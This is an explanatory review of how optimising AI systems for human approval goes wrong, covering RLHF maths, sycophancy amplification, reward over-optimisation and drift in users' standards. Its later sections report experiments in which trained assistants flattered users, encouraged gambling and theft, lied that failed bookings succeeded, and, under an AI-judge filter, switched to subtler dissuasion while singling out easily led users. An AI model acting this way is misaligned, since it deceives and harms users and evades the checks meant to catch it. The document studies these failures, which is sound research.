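# Optimising against human judgement: exploiting the judge, leaving the judge intact, and detecting drift

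## What it means to optimise against human judgement

Developers optimise many AI systems against human judgement, which means they adjust the system to earn more approval from people. To measure approval of a chat assistant, they ask raters which of two answers is better or collect the thumbs-up that users leave under a reply. Video sites count clicks. More approval often does mean a better product, but approval can also rise when the people who give it gain nothing or are harmed, and the approval figures look the same in either case.

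In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chat assistant on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can attach to a reply. People use this assistant for relationship support, recommendations and help with personal writing, among other things. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a model to predict which replies would get one, and gave its prediction a weight in training alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of the assistant, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the version that gave predicted hearts no weight, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of real hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

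The replies became more cheerful, but in the 0.3 version they also scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and the share containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Sometimes the assistant said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. This happened because people tend to leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

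### Three ways for approval to rise

Suppose a user asks such an assistant whether to quit a job. After training, the assistant may ask about savings and notice periods, and get a heart because the advice helped. Or it may praise the user's courage. Many people like praise whatever the merits of the plan, and did before this assistant existed, so in this case the assistant has learned to exploit a fixed weakness in how users rate. The user's judgement may also change over months of warm agreement, so that they start giving hearts to replies they would once have found empty and stop giving them to blunt advice they would once have found useful.

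A little notation separates these. Let V(y) be the good that approval of a reply y should indicate, J₀(y) the user's rating of it before training, and J₁(y) the rating the same user would give it later. The user's original error is e(y) = J₀(y) − V(y). Write E₀ for an average over the replies of the old assistant and E₁ for an average over those of the new one. Then

E₁[J₁] − E₀[J₀] = (E₁[V] − E₀[V]) + (E₁[e] − E₀[e]) + E₁[J₁ − J₀].

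The left side is the rise in approval, and the right side adds up the improvement in the replies, the gain from the user's existing errors, and the change in the user. If approval climbs from 60 to 70 replies in a hundred, better advice might account for two of the ten points, flattery for five, and the change in the user's standards for three. A trial that compares reaction rates between groups of users, as Meta's did, measures only the total. The fall in helpfulness is a hint that better replies do not explain all of the 28%, but the helpfulness score is also a judgement, because it came from a model of paid annotators' opinions. The trial gives no evidence about whether users' standards changed.

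The objection that V does not exist apart from the judge plainly fails for code, which either runs or doesn't, but it is stronger for comfort after a bad day, where the user's own verdict may be most of what there is. A common answer is to idealise the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for the verdict of an overseer who understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit. By that standard a judge's actual rating can still be wrong, and people do take back ratings on reflection. The standard helps less when the user has changed, because the person before the change and the person after it might reflect for a long time and still disagree.

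### From comparisons to a training signal

The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and usually on examples of good answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest of the process into three steps.

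1. People give feedback. Typically the model writes two answers to one prompt and a person picks the better.
2. The developers fit a reward model, a second network that assigns each answer a number, so that the answers people picked tend to get the higher numbers.
3. The developers train the policy, which is the rule by which the system chooses its outputs. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable.

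The second step needs an assumption about how ratings relate to value. The usual one treats the rater as noisily rational: the larger the difference in value, the more reliably the rater picks the better answer. For two answers A and B with values r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

With no difference, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. With a difference of 1, the rater picks the better answer 73% of the time, and with a difference of 2, 88%. The formula allows only for random errors, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people also depart from their own best judgement in systematic ways, which random noise cannot represent. If raters consistently like flattery, the fitted reward will therefore be higher for flattering answers, as if flattery made them better.

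In the third step developers add a penalty for leaving the starting policy. The policy π maximises

E[r̂(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r̂ is the reward model's score and π₀ the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities for its outputs have moved from the old ones, and is zero when the two are identical. β is the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty and the harder the training pushes towards high scores. (Many texts use the letter the other way round. In the textbook by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, β is the weight of the penalty itself, so a large β there means a cautious policy.)

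Lambert reports that leading models now go through many rounds of training, and that much of the reward comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Human approval is one signal among several, and its relative weight matters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users against the facts or sound judgement.

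Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products in a feed, learn from users' behaviour instead of annotators' comparisons. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that shows a list of items, lets the user pick one, and aims for engagement, such as clicks. In textbook RLHF, each episode is one prompt and one answer, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. A recommender serves the same person repeatedly, and today's feed may change how that person responds tomorrow. Older recommenders aimed only at the next click, but developers increasingly train them for engagement over weeks or months, and over such a period a system can gain engagement by making a person easier to please. Chat assistants that learn from their own users' reactions fall somewhere between the two, because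 they have a reward model but it imitates the judgements of people who use the assistant repeatedly.

### Terms

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for this subject. "Human referent", "value extraction" and "forbearance" in particular are not standard terms.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Human referent, or "the judge" | The human judgement or preference that defines success for a system |
| Proxy | A measurable stand-in for the referent, such as a click, a heart or a reward model's score |
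| Value extraction | Raising measured approval through the judge's errors or by changing the judge, without the good that approval should indicate |
| Referent preservation | Serving a judgement without exploiting it and without steering how it develops |
| Forbearance | Leaving untaken the reward that exploiting or changing the judge would bring |
| Drift | Change over time in the standard by which a person judges the same thing |
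| Natural drift | Drift that would have happened without the system |
| Induced drift | The further drift that the system causes |
| Baseline policy | The behaviour, often doing nothing, against which one measures a system's influence |
| Influence incentive | A property of an objective under which every best policy changes how the person's preferences develop |
| Lock-in | Holding people to the preferences they had at one time, against later change they might have had good reason to make |

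The literature has several partial synonyms for value extraction. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "feedback gaming", and calls users "gameable" if an AI system can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) uses "social reward hacking" for an AI system's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that increase a short-term reward but harm the user's long-term well-being. Neither term requires intent, and the second paper describes the problem as perhaps most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it.

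Drift is usually called "preference shift", and the distinction between natural and induced shifts comes from Carroll et al. (2022). Nobody can observe natural drift in a person who is using the system, so Carroll and colleagues approximate it by asking how preferences would change under a recommender that picks items at random. Induced drift is not always bad. A good teacher changes what students admire, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) lists moral education and anti-smoking campaigns among the cases where institutions deliberately shape preferences and most people approve. Value extraction covers only the changes that raise approval without the corresponding good.

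If an assistant gives a sober answer about a user's plan to quit when praising the plan would have earned a heart reaction, it scores lower on the measure its developers are watching.

### Errors in the proxy, errors in the judge, and a changed judge

When approval diverges from quality, the cause may be a flaw in the proxy, a flaw in the judge, or a change in the judge. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) separates the first two by listing two assumptions behind RLHF: that reward models represent raters faithfully, and that raters recognise good performance.

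The reward model is a proxy for the raters' judgement, and it can misrepresent that judgement. Lambert describes, for example, policies that repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk in the reward model gives them high scores. No rater would like the result, so asking the raters exposes the fault, and training the reward model on more or better comparisons can fix it.

If raters approve of something bad, asking them again produces the same mistake, and a more faithful reward model copies it more exactly. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which a robotic hand was meant to learn to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image of the scene, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight, where it seemed to be touching the object. They also cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The remedy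 here is to give the judge more information or a second AI system that points out flaws. This has limits because, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, people may be biased even about fairly simple questions.

Neither repair works if the judge's standard has changed. Fresh comparisons will accurately record the new standard, and helping people as they rate will not reveal that the standard used to be different. Detecting the change requires comparing judgements over time, for instance by having people re-judge the same items, called anchor items, at intervals. Preventing the change requires an objective that does not reward the system for causing it.

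Real cases mix proxy errors with errors by the judge. Meta's goodbyes look mostly like a proxy error, because users who sent a heart at the end of a chat were probably saying "thanks, I'm leaving" more than "this was the best possible reply". But Han and colleagues also found that users gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, and that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. The judge is at fault when a user rewards a false answer because they believe it is true.

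### The assumption of a fixed judge

Casper and colleagues represent the human as a single symbol with a single reward function, and neither has a time index. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that existing methods also represent a person's preferences with one static reward function, and builds a formal model that lets preferences change. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), even personalised assistants fail to account for later changes in the user or in society, because they target the user's currently inferred preferences.

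The assumption is defensible in the textbook setting, where paid annotators compare answers to prompts from a fixed dataset and the training episode ends with each answer. The policy has no later step at which it could gain reward from having changed an annotator. The assumption is harder to defend once developers collect ratings from regular users and repeat the cycle, because the people who supply the next round of data have already used the model from the previous round.

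Psychologists would also question whether there is a stable standard. Kanwal and Tran review decades of experiments showing that the way a question is asked helps to produce the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, and their preferences vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. So one person can judge the same thing differently within an afternoon without any drift. Measuring drift therefore requires keeping both the question and the item fixed.

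### The judge as an object of study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has made human judgement a research subject of its own. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that people's judgements enter at every stage: in choosing training data, in the preferences that models learn from, in audits, and in oversight of systems at work. Yet the cognitive and social properties of these judgements, they write, "remain strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

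- biased and context-sensitive judgement, of which the framing experiments are an example;
- plural and contested values, so that it matters who does the rating (OpenAI once reported that roughly half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals);
- limited attention and throughput, which gets worse when pay per item rewards haste;
- limited counterfactual reasoning, as when a user rating career advice has to guess how the other choice would have gone;
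- expertise-limited verification, where the rater lacks the knowledge to check the work.

The last of these grows as models become more capable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that are hard to supervise, and concludes that training directly on such approval will not be enough.

AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* treats this as the problem of designing a procedure that yields a good training signal from raters who have known flaws and know less than the model they are rating. Its candidates include weighting each rating by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, letting them discuss a case first, and giving them AI assistants, though it is an open question whether people will ignore such help or follow it slavishly. These are mostly remedies for errors in the judge, and the five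 bottlenecks do not list changes in the judge separately. Such changes could make pooling less effective, because pooling works by cancelling errors that differ from rater to rater. If all the raters have spent a year with the same assistant, any effect it has had on their standards may be an error they share.

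## How optimisation magnifies the errors of an unchanging judge

Optimisation can do a great deal of damage even when the raters' standards stay the same. If raters lean slightly towards replies that agree with the user, a system trained on their ratings may end up agreeing almost every time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens and how large the effect is. They look at prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and count a reply as sycophantic if it endorses the false claim.

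### How training reweights replies

The policy that maximises the RLHF objective, the expected score minus the KL penalty, has an exact form:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β·r(y)) / Z.

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for reply y. Z is the average of exp(β·r) over the starting policy's replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Perfect training would therefore change only how common each reply is among those the starting policy could already give, by a weight that grows exponentially with the score. Scoring one point higher multiplies that weight by about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 20 at β = 3.

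Now let g(y) be 1 if a reply agrees with the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. E₀ is again the average over the starting policy's replies, and E_β is the average over the trained policy's. Then

E_β[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(β·r)) / Z.

This follows because the new average of g is E₀[g·exp(β·r)] / Z, and subtracting E₀[g] leaves the covariance of g and the weight exp(β·r) under the starting policy, divided by Z. So agreement becomes more common if the starting policy's agreeing replies tend to have larger weights than its other replies. The same identity holds for length, cheerfulness or any other property of a reply.

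Take a starting policy that agrees with a certain false claim 30% of the time, and a reward model that gives agreement a score of 1 and correction a score of 0. At β = 1, Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7, or about 1.52. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72, or about 0.36. Dividing gives 0.24, so agreement rises from 30% to 54%. At β = 2 it reaches 76%, and at β = 3 it reaches 90%. The scores are the same throughout, and only the pressure differs. (β has no natural scale, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β.)

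The change contains the factor 0.3 × 0.7, the product of the starting shares of agreeing and correcting replies. Shapira and colleagues infer that amplification practically disappears when the starting policy is confident of the facts, which is true at moderate pressure. A policy that agrees 0.1% of the time at first agrees only 2% of the time at β = 3. At β = 10 it agrees 96% of the time, so a confident starting policy delays the effect but doesn't rule it out.

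### Average scores and rare high scores

When β is small, exp(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the change in agreement is roughly

β · p(1 − p) · (mean score of agreeing replies − mean score of correcting replies),

where p is the starting share of agreement. This gives the mean-gap condition: under weak pressure, agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average. With the numbers above and β = 0.1, the approximation and the exact formula both give a rise of about 2.1 percentage points.

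Under strong optimisation pressure, average scores can mislead because the exponential weight depends mostly on the highest scores. The exact condition compares the average of exp(β·r) between agreeing and correcting replies. Shapira and colleagues use a small constructed example to show that a few very high scores can reverse the direction of the change. The second row of the table gives numerical values for their example, and the third swaps the roles of agreement and correction.

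| Scores | Agreement at the start | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement scores 1, correction 0 | 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| The same, except that 1% of corrections score 3 | 30% | 49% | 39% | 9% |
| Correction scores 1, agreement 0, except that 1% of agreeing replies score 3 | 30% | 16% | 23% | 64% |

The third row is the worrying one. Corrections score far higher on average, and a developer who tested the reward model with mild pressure would see agreement fall by almost half. But harder training on the same scores would raise agreement to more than twice its original level. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if extreme scoring errors are common enough, a policy can earn unlimited reward under a KL penalty while being no better than the starting policy. The reward models they measured did not seem to have such errors.

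### Picking the best of several replies

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. They sample N replies, score them and send the user the highest scorer, a method known as best-of-N. A larger N means more optimisation pressure. If U(y) is the share of the starting policy's replies that score no higher than y, the change in any behaviour is

N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1)).

In the worked example one can get the answer directly. The chosen reply corrects the user only if all N candidates do, which has probability 0.7 to the power N. So agreement rises to 76% with 4 samples and to more than 99% with 16. (The formula assumes that no two replies tie. Adding tiny random differences to the scores makes it give the same figures.)

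Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. If agreement scored 0.01 more than correction instead of a whole point more, training at β = 3 would raise agreement only from 30% to 31%, but the best of 4 answers would still agree 76% of the time. Real scores also vary with length, clarity and accuracy, and these differences would usually outweigh such a small gap. Rare high-scoring answers matter only when N is large enough for the sample to be likely to include one. With the scores in the second row of the table, the best of 16 agrees 89% of the time and the best of 100 about half the time.

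### From raters to the reward gap

Optimisation magnifies a gap between scores, and in RLHF the scores come from comparisons. The relevant comparisons here are mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it. If p is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply in a mixed pair, the log-odds for that pair are ln(p / (1 − p)). The bias statistic B is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs.

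Shapira and colleagues prove that if the raters' choices fit the noisily rational formula and the reward model has unlimited data, the mean gap in the learned scores equals B, so the reward favours agreement on average exactly when B is positive. Raters who choose the agreeing reply 73% of the time produce a gap of one point, as in the worked example. Raters who choose it 55% of the time produce a gap of only 0.2. Optimising for a gap of 0.2 raises agreement from 30% to 34% at β = 1, but to 76% at β = 10.

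B can be negative even when agreeing replies win most comparisons. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing replies beat corrections 70% of the time, and the other tenth are so bad that they win one comparison in 10,000. Agreeing replies then win 63% of the time overall, but B is about −0.16, because a near-certain loss has a very large negative log-odds. The sign of B predicts whether agreement rises or falls only when optimisation pressure is very weak, because stronger optimisation soon discards the terrible replies. In this example, agreement has already climbed to 47% at β = 1.

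Actual choices never fit the formula exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also give a bound that allows for error. If all the relevant probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions differ from the raters' true probabilities by ε on average, the mean gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the bound guarantees a gap in favour of agreement only if B exceeds 0.22. Raters produce a B of roughly that size if they choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time.

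To measure how biased raters are, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in terms of 23 features, then estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. But no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

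A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. It measures how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which comes from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of this came from cases where the user was right. For false moral or interpersonal claims, however, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so a single number for rater bias would hide large differences between datasets and types of claim.

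Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour agreement: it feels supportive, and the rater may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, since people there vote on answers to their own questions, but the three datasets also differ in their instructions and prompts. Comparing raters with one another would not reveal a bias they share, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out for biases that arise from common working conditions.

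Sycophancy can also come from sources other than raters. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a model can pick up sycophantic agreement from neutral preference data, depending on which teacher model generated that data.

### Reward gaps in practice

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure, and in others the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The replies generated to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.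 The proportion was similar for three reward models that ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

They then sorted the prompts by the direction of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. This is good evidence for the theory because the measured gaps predicted both the rise and the fall.

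The 30–40% figure is less reliable. An instruction to support the user changes a reply's tone as well as its content, and a reward model may simply score an encouraging tone higher. The team did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Not every prompt contains an error to correct; in one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are also small compared with those large developers use.

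On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, the gap was mostly reversed, so the same pressure should make a model more truthful. That may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against the reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2. Best-of-N reduced two forms of sycophancy, but during reinforcement learning the model's feedback came to depend more on what the user liked, and the model repeated users' mistakes more often. In a separate test on the hardest misconceptions, they used the reward model to choose among 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. About 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth chose.

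### A penalty on agreement

If the trouble is a gap in the scores, developers could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It takes λ off the score of every reply that endorses a false claim, with

λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)},

where m₁ is the average of exp(β·r) among the starting policy's agreeing replies and m₀ the same average among its correcting replies. In the worked example, m₁ is exp(β) and m₀ is 1, so λ is 1 at any pressure. The penalty cancels the one-point advantage, and agreement goes back to 30%. In the third row of the table λ is 0 at β = 1 and β = 2, and 0.47 at β = 3, so a developer who set the penalty under mild pressure would have none in place when it became necessary.

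The penalty guarantees that training will not make agreement more common than it was in the starting policy. It also guarantees that, of all policies that meet this limit, the penalised one is the closest in KL divergence to what training would otherwise have produced. Among correcting replies, for instance, the relative probabilities are the same as under ordinary training. But the penalty does not make a model less sycophantic than it was at the start, so a policy that starts by endorsing a falsehood 30% of the time may go on doing so.

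It also requires the developers to know which prompts contain a false claim, which replies endorse it, and what m₁ and m₀ are for each prompt. Estimating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one shared value, which weakens the guarantee to an average over prompts. The detector must also catch replies that endorse a claim by what they leave out, and optimisation may teach the policy to produce whichever endorsements the detector misses. On questions too hard for the raters, the developers may not know which claims are false either.

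Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward lowered sycophancy under best-of-N. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a similar result for a reward built from written criteria. A heavier penalty on sycophancy made a model's rating of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. Some difference in ratings remained, partly because the grading of sycophancy was imprecise.

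### AI judges

Shapira and colleagues also say their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or AI judges, which would avoid inheriting the biases of human raters. This is optimistic on present evidence, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models used as judges chose the sycophantic reply about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a small model against AI judges with fixed rubrics. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without any mention of sycophancy. Some rubrics rewarded it anyway. For example, the social harmony rubric favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one model on a rubric that emphasised it and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite.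 After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

Each judge's rubric stayed the same, and the behaviour drifted further as training went on, as expected in theory. But three points is a modest effect, and the team deliberately chose values likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

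### Over-optimisation of the reward model

Sycophancy is a special case of over-optimisation, which Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes as training that pushes a proxy until the real objective, after improving at first, gets worse. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. An over-optimised policy can earn high scores on new prompts too, because the fault is in what the scores measure.

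Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stand in for the human. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised policies against those. The small models' scores kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

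- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, which peaks at d = a/(2b);
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their decline began later. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

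Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. As more replies are sampled, the top-scoring reply is more likely to be one the proxy overrates. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

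In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much optimisation pressure a given amount of data can support. They prove in a simplified model that the attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. They tested the dependence on M using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score tracked √log M closely, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

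More data therefore raises the ceiling only slowly. By the formula alone, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by about 40%. The formula also implies that K should grow only as fast as log M, because pressure beyond that point adds no attainable gain and risks the decline.

In both sets of experiments, the gold model is correct by definition, so the curves show the damage from a reward model that misrepresents its judge. Gao and colleagues list the judge's own mistakes as a separate source of over-optimisation that their setup leaves out. Shapira and colleagues instead assume that the raters are biased and that the reward model represents them perfectly.

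More data does not remove the raters' bias. In the worked example, suppose the scores are the raters' true opinion and only corrections help the user. As β goes from 0 to 3, average approval rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while the share of useful replies falls from 70% to 10%. Approval never falls, so a developer who planned to stop training when approval peaked would never stop.

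## What language models learned when people's approval was the reward

Shapira and colleagues' formulas predict how far training will amplify a habit that raters favour, but not which habits a model will pick up or how harmful they will be. Two experiments from 2024 give some idea. In one, researchers trained chat assistants on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the other, researchers trained models on more conventional reward signals and then paid people to check the models' work. The models all had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, so the experiments are better evidence about mechanisms than about how current assistants behave.

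### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues asked what might happen if a company trained an assistant on its own users' ratings, which cost it nothing to collect. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already been through safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The assistant talks to simulated users. Another language model had written about 128,000 opening situations for this purpose.
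2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs-up, and the sixteenth with the lowest as thumbs-down.
4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes the first group of replies more likely and the second less likely. It needs only replies marked good or bad, where ordinary RLHF needs pairs.

The updated assistant then begins the next round, and the process stops when ratings level off. The team ran this in four settings.

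| Setting | Situation | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants approval for giving in to a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Lie that the booking went through, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | A user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
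| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before training, nearly all the assistant's replies were unproblematic, except for some of its advice on actions and a strong tendency to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, then became more extreme. In variants of therapy talk, its rate reached 100% on the most dangerous topics with the users who rewarded it. When a simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, wanted reassurance about taking medication from work to sell for gambling money, the trained assistant called the plan clever.

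This surprised the team, because the best-rated replies often went directly against the model's safety training, and the method finds new behaviour only through random variation in replies. Repetition probably helps, because when a slightly more indulgent reply gets into the top sixteenth, the next round starts from a more indulgent assistant, and replies that were at first too rare to appear become common enough to reward.

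The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Some of the behaviour also carried over between settings. An assistant trained only on advice about actions consistently lied about bookings. Training over conversations of up to ten turns did not make the behaviour much worse, but the team found such training unstable and considered this a limitation of their method.

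The simulated users' standards never changed. Williams and colleagues called the behaviour "gaming" rather than the established "feedback tampering", because tampering suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. Advice on actions comes closest to such a change, since the advice affects what the user does and the user's experience then affects later ratings.

### How the assistant came to single out 2% of users

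Many real people in therapy would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. The team therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user, and only the "gameable" kind rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The assistant received background notes on each user, which for gameable users mentioned traits such as following suggestions without question. Even when gameable users made up 2% of the population, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller percentages.

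A small calculation shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose encouragement scores 4 points higher than honest advice with gameable users and 4 points lower with everyone else. An assistant that can't tell them apart would lose 3.84 points on average by encouraging everyone (0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 4 = −3.84). But if the notes distinguish the two groups, the assistant can encourage only the gameable users, gaining 4 points with each of them and losing nothing with the others. A smaller minority gives the assistant fewer chances to learn this, but encouragement still scores higher with those users.

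In further tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had when the notes called users gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful with those users.

They also tried removing the notes. When the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly, the assistant had trouble telling the groups apart after one message but not after two turns. When the opening messages were identical, it had to work out from the rest of the conversation which group a user belonged to, and it often got this wrong. Its conversations were harmful 75% of the time with gameable users and 20% of the time with the others.

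Developers might not notice any of this in ordinary testing. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, even when every user in training had been gameable, and with 2% gameable users there was no difference. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, harmful behaviour that an attacker hides in a model so that only a certain cue sets it off. Here the cue was a gameable user, and training had produced the backdoor without an attacker.

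### Why safety data and AI judges did not fix it

The team first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the assistant look safer even though it was still dangerous to the same users. This is probably because the two kinds of data hardly conflict. An assistant can learn to handle the general requests in the safety data well and still indulge a user whose notes describe them as easily led.

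A filter worked better. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations before each training step and removed the harmful ones. In one version it was given a written list of principles, in another it graded harm on a five-point scale, and in a third the rejected replies became negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting, and the reasons filtering fell short also varied by setting.

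The judge was good at recognising harm in therapy talk and political questions, and the conversations it let through were much milder than the assistant's average output. Yet the assistant could still learn to give harmful replies consistently, because the borderline cases that the judge accepted still leaned towards harm and the assistant generalised from them.

In the booking setting, the judge missed much of the problem, even though the team had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deception. With the filter on, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, a lie users would have discovered anyway. Instead it learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This also avoided a bad rating, and the judge was worse at detecting it. When a filter catches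 only the obvious tactic, the subtle one becomes the most rewarding option left. The judge also missed much of the nudging in advice on actions.

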